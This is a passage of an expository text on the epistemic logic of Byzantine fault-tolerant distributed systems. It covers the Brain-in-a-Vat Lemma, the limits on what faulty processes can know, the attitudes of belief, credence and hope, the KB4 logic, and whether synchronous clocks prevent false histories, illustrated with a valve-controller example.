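Let agent *i* be gullible, let every other agent be delayable and fallible, and let the system be non-excluding. Choose a set Byz of other agents that are to be faulty. It may be empty, but together with agent *i* it must stay within the limit, so 1 + |Byz| ≤ *f*. In each of the first *t* rounds, apply Fake to agent *i*, BFreeze to the agents in Byz and CFreeze to everyone else. The lemma then makes four claims about the modified run *r*′:

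1. The run obeys the protocols and the rules for each round.
2. Agent *i*'s history is unchanged, so *r*′<sub>i</sub>(*m*) = *r*<sub>i</sub>(*m*) for every time *m* ≤ *t*.
3. All other agents are still in their initial states, so *r*′<sub>j</sub>(*m*) = *r*<sub>j</sub>(0) for every *j* ≠ *i* and every *m* ≤ *t*.
4. Agent *i* and the agents in Byz are faulty from the first round on, and all others are correct up to time *t*.

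**The environment may issue the altered events.** For the round after time *m* in the original run, the adversary chose some set *X* from the options that the environment's protocol offered at time *m*. That protocol depends on the time but not on past events, so it also offers *X* at time *m* in the modified run, despite the completely different past. Without this impartiality, the environment might offer a delivery of OPEN, real or false, only after a tank had filled, and the proof would fail at this step.

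The proof then transforms *X*. It can remove the other agents' events, one agent at a time, because those agents are delayable. Once only agent *i*'s events remain, the proof can replace them with the faults that Fake prescribes, because agent *i* is gullible. These faults are compatible, since they include no real events and at most one system event. The proof can also add fail(*j*) for each agent *j* in Byz, because those agents are fallible. Each change produces another set that the environment's protocol offers, so the adversary may choose the final one.

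The agents' own protocols are not an obstacle. Each protocol offers at least one set of actions, and the adversary can pick any set, because filtering will remove all the actions in it.

**The filters remove none of the altered events.** In every round the faulty agents are *i* and the members of Byz, at most *f* in all, so every fault stays. The modified rounds contain no real deliveries, so none lacks a sender. No agent has received go, so none takes any action under its protocol, as the three interventions prescribe.

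**The deceived agent's history stays the same.** The argument is by induction on time. At time 0, the two histories are equal because both runs start from the same initial states. Suppose that they are equal at time *m*. What agent *i* added next in the original run falls under one of three cases:

- If it recorded events or actions, Fake contains a fault that leaves the same entry for each of them, and no fault that leaves any other entry.
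- If it recorded no event or action but received go or sleep, it added an empty entry. In the modified run, sleep(*i*) makes it add an empty entry too.
- If it recorded nothing and received neither go nor sleep, it added nothing. In the modified run, the round contains only faults that leave no entry, so it again adds nothing.

In each case the histories are also equal at time *m* + 1, and so they are equal at every time up to *t*.

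**The other agents never leave their initial states.** An agent under CFreeze has no events and takes no actions. An agent under BFreeze has only the event fail(*j*), which leaves no entry. Neither receives go or sleep, so neither adds even an empty entry. The agents under CFreeze are not faulty, while agent *i* and the agents in Byz became faulty in round ½. This proves the fourth claim.

After time *t*, the environment and the agents follow the ordinary rules, which completes the first claim. Because the system is non-excluding, at least one such continuation also meets the requirements on whole runs. The resulting run belongs to *R*, so agent *i* must consider it possible.

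### What no agent can know

At time *t*, agent *i* cannot tell the modified run from the original one. With Byz empty, several statements are false in the modified run at once. No action or event has correctly occurred for any agent, agent *i* is not correct, and no other agent is faulty. Write occ(*o*) for the statement that the action or event *o* has correctly occurred for at least one agent. Then for every run *r*, every time *t* > 0, every *o* and every other agent *k*:

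(*I*, *r*, *t*) ⊨ ¬*K*<sub>i</sub> occ(*o*) ∧ ¬*K*<sub>i</sub> correct<sub>i</sub> ∧ ¬*K*<sub>i</sub> ¬correct<sub>k</sub>.

In words, the agent does not know that *o* correctly occurred, that it is itself correct, or that agent *k* is faulty. For the first two parts, Kuznets and colleagues assume that *f* ≥ 1, that agent *i* is gullible and that the other agents are delayable. They do not need to assume that the other agents are fallible, because the proof never uses BFreeze when Byz is empty.

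The first part includes the agent's own actions. Agent 1 knows its protocol, which required it to open the valve once it had recorded OPEN. It still does not know that it opened the valve, because it follows its protocol only in rounds when it receives go, and it cannot observe go.

An agent with a thousand entries in its log does not know that at least one of them correctly occurred, because a single modified run makes all the entries false together. The agent therefore cannot know that most entries are accurate, even if so many errors at once would seem incredible.

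For the same reason, an agent cannot know that another agent is faulty. Suppose agent 1 records a message that agent 2's protocol never permits. Either agent 2 sent it through a fault, or agent 1 imagined receiving it. Agent 1 cannot rule out the second possibility, even if agent 2 is sending such messages in every round.

The same limits on knowledge hold at time 0, even though the result is stated only for *t* > 0. Nothing has happened yet, so there is no event or faulty agent to know about. Every agent is correct, but a gullible agent does not know this about itself, because an asynchronous agent in its initial state cannot tell whether any time has passed. If the first round contains only fail(1), agent 1 has the same history at time 1 as at time 0, although it is now faulty.

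A deceived agent still knows whatever holds in every possible run. In *A New Hope*, van Ditmarsch, Fruzsa and Kuznets give logical laws, physical laws and the specifications of the system as examples. In particular, agent 1 knows that at most *f* agents are faulty. It also knows what is in its log and can reason about what must have happened if it is correct. The definition of belief starts from this conditional reasoning.

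### Why one possible fault is not enough to hide who is correct

If *f* = 0, every agent knows that all agents are correct. If *f* ≥ 1, no agent ever knows that it is itself correct. Whether it can know that another agent is correct depends on whether *f* is exactly 1 or greater than 1.

To show by this method that agent 1 does not know that agent 2 is correct, we need a run in which agent 1 has the same history but agent 2 is faulty. The lemma provides one if Byz contains agent 2. Agent 1, the deceived agent, is also faulty in this run, so *f* must be at least 2. In the three rounds at the plant, adding fail(2) to each round of the modified run would make agent 2 faulty from the start without changing any local history. Since the lemma applies to every original run, no agent can know that another agent is correct when *f* ≥ 2.

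If *f* = 1, agent 1 is the only faulty agent in its brain-in-a-vat run. Agent 2 is correct there, so that run cannot show that agent 1 fails to know that agent 2 is correct. A different run often can. One example is the original run at the plant with fail(2) added to round ½ and nothing else changed. Agent 2 is now faulty, but it still notices the full tank and sends OPEN, and agent 1 has the same log as before. So in the working run agent 1 does not know that agent 2 is correct, even with *f* = 1.

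This does not work in every run, because agent 1 may be able to tell from its log that the single permitted fault lies elsewhere. If the log contains an action that agent 1's protocol did not allow, agent 1 can conclude that it is faulty. Since only one agent can be faulty, it then knows that agents 2 and 3 are correct. Agent 1 can also sometimes know that agent 2 is correct without knowing who is faulty. If it records an OPEN from agent 3, whose protocol never permits sending one, then either agent 3 sent it through a fault or agent 1 imagined it. The faulty agent is therefore 1 or 3, so agent 2 must be correct.

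The difference also matters when reasoning about such systems without constructing runs. To do this, Van Ditmarsch and colleagues adopt two consequences of the brain-in-a-vat scenario as axioms. The first is that no agent knows that it is correct. The second is that a faulty agent never knows whether another agent is correct or faulty. Together they imply that no agent, faulty or not, knows whether another agent is correct or faulty. Suppose that agent 1 knew agent 2 to be correct. By the first axiom, there is a point where agent 1 has the same history but is faulty. It would have the same knowledge there, which contradicts the second axiom. The same argument shows that agent 1 cannot know agent 2 to be faulty.

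For *f* = 1, the second axiom is partly redundant and partly harmful. An agent's inability to know that another agent is faulty already follows from the first axiom and the limit of one faulty agent, because wherever agent 1 is faulty, agent 2 must be correct. The other half of the axiom would prevent a faulty agent from ever knowing that another agent is correct. But with *f* = 1, an agent that discovers its own fault also learns that all the others are correct. The axiom would therefore prevent agents from discovering their own faults, which they must be able to do to repair themselves. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues use both axioms for *f* ≥ 2 but only the first for *f* = 1.

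## Does the deceived agent hold a false belief, or does it only lack knowledge?

An agent in this logic can know only what is true, and the valve controller knows the same things whether it opened the valve or only imagined doing so. Knowledge therefore cannot distinguish a controller that is right about its past from one that is wrong. Expressing that difference requires an attitude that can be false, such as belief.

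Fruzsa defines three weaker attitudes: belief, credence and hope. Under the definitions of belief and credence, the deceived controller is wrong about having opened the valve. Hope cannot settle the question, because a faulty agent hopes for everything. But the logic of hope is simple and can express the brain-in-a-vat limits as axioms.

### Belief as knowledge under an assumption

An agent's beliefs are the conclusions it can reach on the assumption that it is correct:

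*B*<sub>i</sub>φ := *K*<sub>i</sub>(correct<sub>i</sub> → φ).

Agent *i* believes φ if φ is true at every point where *i* has the same local history and is correct. Knowledge also requires φ to be true at the points with that history where *i* is faulty, so a brain-in-a-vat run can show that the agent lacks knowledge but not that it lacks a belief.

The idea comes from *Belief as Defeasible Knowledge* (Moses and Shoham, 1993), which defines belief in terms of knowledge, reversing the well-known definition of knowledge as justified true belief. To believe something is to know it relative to an assumption, so the belief may be false if the assumption is false. A conference paper with the same title (Shoham and Moses, 1989) had already presented the idea. These definitions cover a single agent and leave the assumption open, whereas the Byzantine setting has many agents, each of which assumes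 that it is itself correct.

It matters where the assumption goes in the formula. Fruzsa also considers correct<sub>i</sub> → *K*<sub>i</sub>φ, which would require a correct agent to know φ outright. The controller in the working run is correct but does not know that the valve opened, so this version would not help.

Belief is still a demanding standard for information from other agents. Suppose agent 1 has recorded OPEN from agent 2. It believes that the message arrived and that agent 2 sent it, because the environment delivers only messages that someone sent. It does not believe that the tank was full, because agent 2 may have sent OPEN through a fault even if agent 1 was correct. As Kuznets and colleagues point out, an agent's own faults can make its beliefs false, but misinformation from other agents cannot.

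Agents can still form beliefs about distant events. *A Sufficient Condition for Gaining Belief in Byzantine Fault-Tolerant Distributed Systems* (2023) describes two ways an agent can do this: it can read the fact off its own local history, or it can receive reports along enough separate chains of agents. Suppose the plant had a second tank monitor, agent 4, and still at most one faulty agent. If agent 1 recorded OPEN from both monitors, it would believe that the tank had been full. If agent 1 is correct, both messages are real, and because at most one agent is faulty, at least one monitor is correct and sent OPEN because it had noticed a full tank.

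### The controller's false belief

The claim that the deceived controller has a false belief is an inference from Fruzsa's definitions, not one of her theorems. At time 3 in the modified run *r*′ of the plant, agent 1's log contains entries for the instruction, the opening of the valve and the report. Let *o* be the opening of the valve, rec<sub>1</sub>(*o*) the statement that agent 1 has recorded *o*, and occ<sub>1</sub>(*o*) the statement that *o* has correctly occurred for agent 1.

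1. The log contains an entry for *o*, so rec<sub>1</sub>(*o*) is true. It is also true at every look-alike point, because agent 1 has the same log there.
2. Everything that a correct agent has recorded has correctly occurred. Hence correct<sub>1</sub> ∧ rec<sub>1</sub>(*o*) → occ<sub>1</sub>(*o*) is true at every point of every run.
3. It follows that correct<sub>1</sub> → occ<sub>1</sub>(*o*) is true at every look-alike point, which is the definition of *B*<sub>1</sub> occ<sub>1</sub>(*o*).
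4. In the modified run, agent 1 has done nothing, so occ<sub>1</sub>(*o*) is false.

Together, these steps give

(*I*, *r*′, 3) ⊨ *B*<sub>1</sub> occ<sub>1</sub>(*o*) ∧ ¬occ<sub>1</sub>(*o*).

The controller falsely believes that it correctly opened the valve. The same argument applies to every other entry in its log, so it also falsely believes that it received an instruction and sent a report. Some of its false beliefs are about other agents, such as its belief that agent 2 sent OPEN, when agent 2 is still in its initial state. In the plant with two monitors, a controller that imagined both messages would falsely believe that the tank had been full.

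Every faulty agent falsely believes that it is correct, even if its log is accurate. The definition of belief makes *B*<sub>i</sub> correct<sub>i</sub> always true, because it only requires the agent to be correct wherever it is correct. For example, agent 1 still believes that it is correct after the fault fail(1), which leaves no trace. The belief about the valve is a better example of an agent being fooled, because it concerns a particular event and rests on a false log entry.

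Even this controller could be said not to be wrong about anything. Strictly speaking, it knows only the conditional "if I am correct, I opened the valve", which is true in the modified run because the controller is not correct. Whether to describe this as a belief that it opened the valve is partly a choice of words. The description seems reasonable here because the controller, following its protocol, takes the log entry as settling the matter and ignores any later OPEN. Under a more cautious protocol, the controller might open the valve again whenever a new OPEN arrived. With the same log, it would by definition have the same false belief, but it would be less natural to say that it had been fooled.

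### Credence

The definition of belief gives odd results when an agent discovers its own fault. Suppose agent 1 finds an entry for closing the valve, which its protocol never permits. It then knows that it is faulty, so it is not correct at any look-alike point. The condition for belief therefore holds trivially for every statement, so agent 1 believes both that the valve is open and that it is closed.

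Fruzsa therefore introduces credence, which is belief held by an agent that does not know itself to be faulty:

*Cr*<sub>i</sub>φ := ¬*K*<sub>i</sub>¬correct<sub>i</sub> ∧ *K*<sub>i</sub>(correct<sub>i</sub> → φ).

Philosophers often use "credence" for a degree of confidence, such as 90 percent, but here an agent either has a credence or lacks it. Fruzsa considers agents that malfunction without malice. Such an agent could use the knowledge that it is faulty to limit the damage, especially in a system where it can correct itself. But an agent that may act only on its credences stops acting once it discovers that it is faulty, because it no longer has any credences.

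The deceived controller does not know that it is faulty, because its log is the same as in the original run, where the controller is correct. Its belief that it correctly opened the valve is therefore also a credence, and is just as false.

Credence is arguably closer than belief to what we ordinarily mean by a mistaken opinion. An agent can have a false credence, but it can never have a credence in a contradiction, because it would have to both know and not know that it is faulty. The disadvantage is that an agent that knows it is faulty has no credence even in a logical truth, although it still knows that truth.

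### Hope

The third attitude is meant for describing what agents need before they act. A typical specification puts no requirements on faulty agents. In an agreement problem, for example, all correct agents must settle on the same value, and faulty ones may do anything. It would be too strict to require that every agent believe φ before acting, since a saboteur can act without believing it. Kuznets and colleagues therefore introduced hope, which requires belief only of correct agents:

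*H*<sub>i</sub>φ := correct<sub>i</sub> → *K*<sub>i</sub>(correct<sub>i</sub> → φ).

If agent *i* is faulty, the condition before the first arrow is false, so the whole statement is true for any φ. The deceived controller therefore hopes that it opened the valve, but also that it never touched the valve and that two plus two is five. We can infer only that it is faulty from its hope about the opening, not what is in its log.

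Hope is more useful for describing what one agent can conclude about another. Suppose the pump station, agent 3, records DONE from agent 1. If agent 3 is correct, then agent 1 sent the message. If agent 1 is also correct, it sent DONE in the same round in which it opened the valve, so its log contains the opening and it believes that the opening correctly occurred. But if agent 1 is faulty, it may have sent DONE with no opening in its log, and then it need not believe that there was one. Agent 3 therefore believes only that agent 1 believes it opened the valve if agent 1 is correct, or in symbols *B*<sub>3</sub>*H*<sub>1</sub> occ<sub>1</sub>(*o*).

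According to Fruzsa, readings like this inspired the name "hope", since hope leaves more room for uncertainty than belief. She does not present the attitude as an account of human hope. It also has group versions, which matter when agents have to act together.

### How the four attitudes are related

The three attitudes come apart only when an agent is faulty.

| Agent's situation | Belief | Credence | Hope |
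|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | true conclusions from its log | same as belief | same as belief |
| Faulty without knowing it | conclusions from its log, some of them false | same as belief | everything |
| Faulty and knows it | everything | nothing | everything |

Every agent believes whatever it knows and hopes whatever it believes. Credence implies belief by definition. An agent that knows it is faulty has knowledge but no credences, so knowledge does not always imply credence.

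For a correct agent, belief, credence and hope are equivalent. Suppose a correct agent hopes for φ. Because it is correct, it meets the condition in the definition of hope, so it believes φ. It also cannot know that it is faulty, since knowledge is always true, so its belief is a credence. Conversely, credence implies belief and belief implies hope for every agent.

A correct agent's beliefs are also all true. It believes φ only if φ holds at every point where it has the same log and is correct, and the actual point is one of these points. Its belief is still weaker than knowledge. In the working run, the controller correctly believes that it opened the valve but does not know it. If it knew that it was correct, it would know everything it hoped for, but by the Brain-in-a-Vat Lemma it cannot know that it is correct. In a system without faults, all four attitudes are the same.

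### Having a hope without knowing it

An agent's beliefs and credences depend only on its local history, so it always knows which ones it has. Hope also depends on whether the agent is correct, which its local history does not show, so an agent can have a hope without knowing that it does.

Fruzsa shows this using a model with only two possible situations, or worlds. Agent 1 is correct in the good world G and faulty in the bad world B, and it cannot tell which of them it is in. G can stand for the working run at the plant and B for the faulty run. The table uses ⊥ for a contradiction, a statement false in every world.

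| Statement about agent 1 | In G | In B |
|---|---|---|
| It is correct. | true | false |
| It hopes for ⊥. | false | true |
| It knows that it hopes for ⊥. | false | false |
| It hopes that it is correct. | true | true |
| It hopes that it knows that it is correct. | false | true |

In B, agent 1 hopes for ⊥ because it is faulty and hopes for everything. It does not know that it hopes for ⊥, because it would have to do so in both worlds, and in G it does not. The last two rows, which come from a version of the model by van Ditmarsch and colleagues, show that hoping for something does not imply hoping to know it. In G, agent 1 hopes that it is correct but does not hope to know this, because it cannot rule out B.

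The deceived controller knows some of its hopes. It knows that it hopes it opened the valve, because in both worlds it believes it opened the valve, and belief implies hope. It does not know that it hopes the valve stayed shut, because it has that hope only in world B.

Van Ditmarsch and colleagues conclude that belief and hope are not interchangeable, even for a correct agent. The two are equivalent when the agent is correct, but the agent may not know that they are. Since the agent always knows what it believes, a protocol can make its actions depend on its beliefs, but not in general on its hopes.

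### The logic of hope

Hope was first defined in terms of knowledge and correctness, but one can also ask which laws it obeys by itself. Fruzsa's first list of axioms used a special basic statement, correct<sub>i</sub>, for each agent. Besides the usual laws about drawing conclusions and reflecting on one's hopes, it contained three axioms about correctness:

- correct<sub>i</sub> → (*H*<sub>i</sub>φ → φ): the hopes of a correct agent are true.
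- ¬correct<sub>i</sub> → *H*<sub>i</sub>φ: a faulty agent hopes for everything.
- *H*<sub>i</sub> correct<sub>i</sub>: every agent hopes that it is correct.

These axioms describe hope completely, but the resulting logic is not what logicians call normal. In a normal logic, replacing a basic statement in a law with any other statement gives another law. Replacing correct<sub>i</sub> in the third axiom with "the valve is open" gives the claim that every agent hopes the valve is open, which is not a law. Many standard methods therefore do not apply directly.

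In 2022, van Ditmarsch and colleagues removed the special statements by defining correctness in terms of hope:

correct<sub>i</sub> := ¬*H*<sub>i</sub>⊥.

An agent is correct if it does not hope for a contradiction, ⊥. Hoping for ⊥ is a sign that an agent is faulty, not the cause. A faulty agent hopes for everything, including ⊥, while a correct agent's hopes are all true and so cannot include ⊥.

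With this definition, three axioms are enough, together with ordinary propositional logic and the rule that every agent hopes for whatever is provable. Logicians call the system KB4 after the traditional names of the axioms. The K and B do not stand for knowledge and belief here.

| Axiom | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| K | *H*<sub>i</sub>(φ → ψ) ∧ *H*<sub>i</sub>φ → *H*<sub>i</sub>ψ | An agent hopes for whatever follows from its hopes. |
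| 4 | *H*<sub>i</sub>φ → *H*<sub>i</sub>*H*<sub>i</sub>φ | If an agent hopes for φ, it hopes that it hopes for φ. |
| B | φ → *H*<sub>i</sub>¬*H*<sub>i</sub>¬φ | If φ is true, the agent hopes that it does not hope for the opposite. |

The old axioms about correctness now follow as theorems. To prove that a correct agent's hopes are true, suppose that agent *i* hopes for φ although φ is false. By axiom 4, it hopes that it hopes for φ. By axiom B, applied to the true statement ¬φ, it also hopes that it does not hope for φ. By axiom K, it then hopes for a contradiction, so *H*<sub>i</sub>⊥ holds and the agent is faulty.

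So an agent with a single false hope hopes for everything, and the logic cannot describe an agent whose hopes are consistent but partly false. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues cite this as a reason why axiom B is usually unsuitable for belief, since people and machines can hold beliefs that are consistent but false. The deceived controller holds such beliefs, so describing its mistake requires belief or credence.

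Van Ditmarsch and colleagues report that Goubault, Ledent and Rajsbaum independently arrived at KB4 for synchronous systems in which agents can only crash, a much milder kind of fault. In that work the operator stands for knowledge, and a dead agent is one that "knows" a contradiction. The match suggests that KB4 reflects something general about reasoning with unreliable agents. Both versions of the logic of hope assume that a faulty agent stays faulty, but van Ditmarsch and colleagues later dropped this assumption in their work on repair.

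### Brain-in-a-vat limits as axioms

To state what agents cannot know, van Ditmarsch and colleagues add knowledge, with its usual axioms, to the logic of hope. A further axiom restores the original definition of hope in terms of knowledge, with ¬*H*<sub>i</sub>⊥ in place of correct<sub>i</sub>. The logic needs both operators because no formula that uses only knowledge and ordinary facts can define correctness. They prove this by comparing two models that differ only in whether a certain agent is correct. The models agree on all ordinary facts and on which worlds each agent can tell apart, so every formula about knowledge and ordinary facts has the same truth value in both. No such formula can therefore be equivalent to the statement that this agent is correct.

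The models represent hope with arrows between worlds. An agent hopes for φ in a world if φ is true in every world its hope arrows lead to from there. If it has no hope arrows from a world, it hopes for everything there, so it is faulty. In the two-world model, agent 1 has a single hope arrow, from G to itself. Each of the two brain-in-a-vat axioms introduced earlier can be written as a formula that corresponds exactly to a condition on the hope arrows and on the worlds that an agent considers possible. In the table, *i* and *j* are different agents.

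| Limit | Axiom | Condition on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Agent *i* does not know that it is correct. | ¬*K*<sub>i</sub>¬*H*<sub>i</sub>⊥ | In every world, agent *i* considers possible a world where it has no hope arrows. |
| If agent *i* is faulty, it does not know whether agent *j* is correct or faulty. | *H*<sub>i</sub>⊥ → ¬*K*<sub>i</sub>*H*<sub>j</sub>⊥ ∧ ¬*K*<sub>i</sub>¬*H*<sub>j</sub>⊥ | In every world where agent *i* has no hope arrows, it considers possible a world where agent *j* has some and a world where agent *j* has none. |

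The limit on the number of faulty agents is an axiom too. It requires that some group of *n* − *f* agents be correct. For the plant, with *n* = 3 and *f* = 1, this means that at least two agents do not hope for a contradiction:

(¬*H*<sub>1</sub>⊥ ∧ ¬*H*<sub>2</sub>⊥) ∨ (¬*H*<sub>1</sub>⊥ ∧ ¬*H*<sub>3</sub>⊥) ∨ (¬*H*<sub>2</sub>⊥ ∧ ¬*H*<sub>3</sub>⊥).

At the plant, where *f* = 1, one would use this axiom and only the first one in the table.

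These axioms concern only correctness, and they do not imply the result about events. Suppose the valve opened in both worlds of the two-world model. Agent 1 then knows that it opened, yet the axiom that it does not know itself to be correct still holds. Ruling this out requires adding the limit for events as a separate axiom, ¬*K*<sub>i</sub> occ<sub>i</sub>(*o*).

The argument for the controller's false belief needs two more axioms. The first is that an agent knows what it has recorded, and the second is that whatever a correct agent has recorded has correctly occurred:

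rec<sub>i</sub>(*o*) → *K*<sub>i</sub> rec<sub>i</sub>(*o*) and ¬*H*<sub>i</sub>⊥ ∧ rec<sub>i</sub>(*o*) → occ<sub>i</sub>(*o*).

These imply that an agent believes that every entry in its log correctly occurred, and knows that it believes this. By the axiom for events, for any entry, a world where that entry is false is also possible as far as the agent knows, and the agent has the same belief in that world. So even in the working run, where the controller's belief about the valve is true, the controller cannot rule out that it is false.

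## Does a perfect clock prevent the deception?

In the brain-in-a-vat run at the plant, agents 2 and 3 stayed idle for three rounds. Agent 1 could not notice, because asynchronous agents cannot count rounds. A shared clock might seem to fix this, because if all correct agents act at the same moments and keep count, a controller with a false history might find too many or too few ticks in its log.

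Schlögl and colleagues prove that a clock does not prevent the deception, because a fault that can write an entry for opening a valve can also write one for a tick. An agent that assumes it is itself correct can still use the clock to work out how many shared rounds have passed.

### What a clock adds when agents can only crash

With a clock and an upper limit on delivery times, agents can learn from not receiving a message. *Null Messages, Information and Coordination* (Nataf, Goren and Moses, 2022) starts from Lamport's observation that processes in such a system can "convey information by not doing something". Suppose agent 2 must send NOT FULL to agent 1 in every round until the tank fills, and messages arrive in the round they are sent. If a round ends without a message, agent 1 can infer that the tank is full.

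This inference assumes that agent 2 is working. If agent 2 may have crashed, Nataf and colleagues show that agent 1 learns only that agent 2 has failed or the tank is full. *Silence* (Goren and Moses, 2018) gives a rule for drawing conclusions from silence despite possible crashes. If at most *f* agents can crash, and *f* + 1 agents would each have reported a tank that was not full, then silence from all of them means that the tank is full, because at least one of them is working. With *f* = 1, agent 1 could therefore conclude that the tank is full if agent 2 and a second monitor were both silent.

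Agent 1 must also know that the round is over. Both papers guarantee this by including the current time in every working agent's local state. *Complete Axiomatizations for Reasoning About Knowledge and Time*, by Halpern, van der Meyden and Vardi, defines a synchronous system as one in which an agent can have the same local state at two points only if the time is the same at both. An agent in such a system therefore knows the time by definition, just as a processor in Halpern and Moses's framework knows by definition which messages it has sent.

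Real clocks provide less than this. According to *Efficient counting with optimal resilience* (2015), the clock signal in an integrated circuit usually carries no round number. *Early-Stabilizing Counting* (2026) calls the rounds that a common pulse produces "anonymous", and treats agreement on the current round number as a separate problem when nodes can start in arbitrary states and some are Byzantine. In an example from the 2015 paper with four nodes, one of them faulty, the nodes need five rounds before they start counting together.

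Schlögl and colleagues avoid the problem of arbitrary starting states because every agent starts with no ticks in its log. But their agents also have to count for themselves, and a faulty agent can miscount.

### Rounds in which all correct agents act

Schlögl and colleagues keep the asynchronous model's numbered rounds and its three system events (go, sleep and hibernate). They call a round synced if every agent receives one of these events. Since sleep and hibernate are faults, every correct agent receives go in a synced round.

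A new filter prevents correct agents from acting in unsynced rounds. If even one agent has no system event in a proposed round, the filter deletes every go in that round, so the correct agents either all act or all wait. Any number of unsynced rounds may pass between two synced ones, and agents can still receive messages and notice events in them. The agents' shared clock advances only in synced rounds, and the time *t* remains hidden from them.

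The second change is that whenever an agent receives go, its protocol must make it perform an internal action called a tick, along with anything else it does. Without ticks, an agent could not always tell which rounds were synced. If agent 1's entry for a round contained only recv(2, OPEN), the message might have arrived in a synced round in which agent 1 had nothing to do, or in an unsynced one. With ticks, a correct agent's entry for a round contains a tick exactly when the round is synced.

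A faulty agent can lose count in either direction. The table shows how this can happen to agent 2.

| Round | What happens to agent 2 | Does it record a tick? | Effect on its count |
|---|---|---|---|
| synced | go | yes | stays in step |
| synced | sleep or hibernate | no | falls one behind |
| synced | sleep and an imagined tick | yes | stays in step, though agent 2 is faulty |
| unsynced | no fault | no | stays in step |
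| unsynced | an imagined tick | yes | gets one ahead |

An agent that lags behind may send a report too late, and one that runs ahead may conclude that a deadline has passed before the others have had a chance to meet it. A faulty agent can also perform real actions, such as sending messages, in unsynced rounds, when every correct agent has to wait. This is possible because the environment carries out faulty actions without a go.

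### The lemma for synchronous agents

The synchronous version of the Brain-in-a-Vat Lemma is the same as the asynchronous one, except that the modified run must also obey the synchronous rules.

The construction is also the same, with agent *i* as the deceived agent. The proof that Fruzsa gives for asynchronous agents needs checking at only three points:

1. **The new filter.** It can delete only go events, and the modified run has none before time *t*. The deceived agent receives sleep in place of go, and the frozen agents receive no system event. The filter therefore removes nothing.
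2. **The compulsory tick.** The agents' protocols can no longer propose to do nothing, because every permitted set of actions includes a tick. But an agent without a go cannot carry out its protocol's actions, so the filtering phase removes these ticks along with everything else the protocols propose.
3. **The ticks in the log.** If agent *i* really ticked in the original run, its history in the modified run must still contain that tick. A tick is an action like any other, so the fault fake(*i*, noop ↦ tick) writes the same entry.

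The rest of the proof carries over, with the same conditions on the agents and the environment.

Agents in a synchronous system can be idle for a long time without a fault, because synchrony in this model requires correct agents to act in the same rounds but sets no deadline for the first such round. In the modified run, no correct agent acts before time *t*, so none acts without the others. A fair schedule can still require infinitely many synced rounds, because they can all come later.

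### What remains unknowable

Schlögl and colleagues derive the same limits on knowledge for synchronous agents as for asynchronous ones, including the additional limit for *f* ≥ 2. In particular, a synchronous agent still does not know that any given action or event has correctly occurred.

These limits apply to the clock itself, since a tick is an action. However many ticks an agent has recorded, it does not know that a synced round has occurred, because the modified run contains none before time *t*. The log does not necessarily give an upper limit on the number of synced rounds either, because an agent may have no entry for a round if a fault makes it hibernate through that round.

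### Counting rounds on the assumption of being correct

The positive result concerns what an agent can infer if it assumes that it is correct. Write synced = *k* for the statement that exactly *k* synced rounds have taken place so far. If agent *i* has recorded *k* ticks at time *t* of run *r*, then

(*I*, *r*, *t*) ⊨ *K*<sub>i</sub>(correct<sub>i</sub> → synced = *k*).

To prove this, take any run *r*′ and time *t*′ at which agent *i* is correct and has the same local history. We need to show that exactly *k* synced rounds have taken place by *t*′.

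1. In each synced round before *t*′, agent *i* received a system event. It is correct, so this event was neither sleep nor hibernate and must have been go. Its protocol therefore made it tick, and it recorded the tick.
2. In each unsynced round before *t*′, the filter left no go, so agent *i* did not tick by following its protocol. Since it is correct, no fault wrote a tick into its log. It therefore recorded no tick.
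3. Each round adds at most one entry to the log, and a tick appears at most once in an entry. The number of recorded ticks therefore equals the number of synced rounds.

Agent *i* has the same log at this point as at the actual one, so it has *k* ticks there too, and exactly *k* synced rounds have taken place. This holds at every look-alike point where the agent is correct, which proves the formula.

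By the definition of belief, the agent believes that *k* synced rounds have passed. If the agent is correct, this belief is true. By the same argument, it can also conclude that every correct agent has recorded *k* ticks. An asynchronous agent cannot draw this conclusion, because other correct agents may have been active in far more or far fewer rounds than it has.

### Three ticks at the plant

The plant example now has synchronous agents. In the original run, all three agents work and the first three rounds are synced. In the modified run, agent 1 is the brain in the vat and the other two agents are frozen. The fault fail(1) also occurs in every modified round but leaves no entry, so the table omits it.

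| Round | Agent 1's entry in both runs | What happens in the original run | What happens in the modified run |
|---|---|---|---|
| ½ | tick | All three agents receive go and tick. Agent 2 notices the full tank. | Agent 1 receives sleep and imagines the tick. |
| 1½ | recv(2, OPEN); tick | All three agents receive go and tick. Agent 2 sends OPEN, and it arrives. | Agent 1 receives sleep and imagines the delivery and the tick. |
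| 2½ | open valve; send(3, DONE); tick | All three agents receive go and tick. Agent 1 opens the valve and sends DONE, and it arrives. | Agent 1 receives sleep and imagines the opening, the report and the tick. |

At time 3, agent 1 has recorded three ticks in both runs, so it believes that three synced rounds have passed. This is true in the original run, where agents 2 and 3 also have three ticks each. The modified run has had no synced rounds, because agents 2 and 3 received no system events and so recorded no ticks. In both runs, agent 1 knows that if it is correct, three synced rounds have passed.

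This also affects what agent 1 can infer from silence. Suppose agent 1 had recorded three ticks and no messages, and agent 2 was supposed to send NOT FULL in every synced round until the tank filled. If the ticks were imaginary, agent 2 would have had no chance to send anything, so its silence would not be evidence about the tank. A second monitor would not help, because it would have had no chance to send either. The rule of *f* + 1 silent agents works in the crash model because agents there cannot be wrong about whether the round is over.

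### A clock that cannot be wrong

A clock with imaginary ticks is arguably not perfect, so suppose instead that every agent's local state contains the true time *t*, as Halpern and colleagues require, and that no fault can alter it. Agent 1 could then no longer be wrong about the time, but it could still be wrong about everything else in its log. The modified run copies the original round by round, so agent 1 has each false entry at the same time as it had the real one, and its clock reads the same in both runs. The frozen agents' states would now change with the time, but these agents would still have done nothing and noticed no events.

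A reliable count of synced rounds would be more useful to agent 1. The count would be three in the original run and zero in the modified one, so agent 1 could tell them apart. But it would also be three in another run, made from the original by replacing only agent 1's events and actions with faults. Agents 2 and 3 still receive go in every round and agent 1 receives sleep, so all three rounds are synced. The tank fills and agent 2 sends OPEN, but agent 1 only imagines receiving it, opening the valve and sending DONE.

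Agent 1 then has the same log and count as in the original run, although the valve never opened. So even with a reliable count of synced rounds, it does not know that it opened the valve. Agent 1 is wrong about less in this run than in the brain-in-a-vat run, and this run is ruled out if agent 3 is already the one permitted faulty agent.

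## Do reliable delivery and broadcast prevent it?

In the brain-in-a-vat run, agent 1 records an exchange of messages with agents 2 and 3, while those two send and receive nothing. It is easy to cut an agent off in this way when the network loses or delays messages, so a designer might try to prevent the deception by guaranteeing that every message reaches every agent at once.

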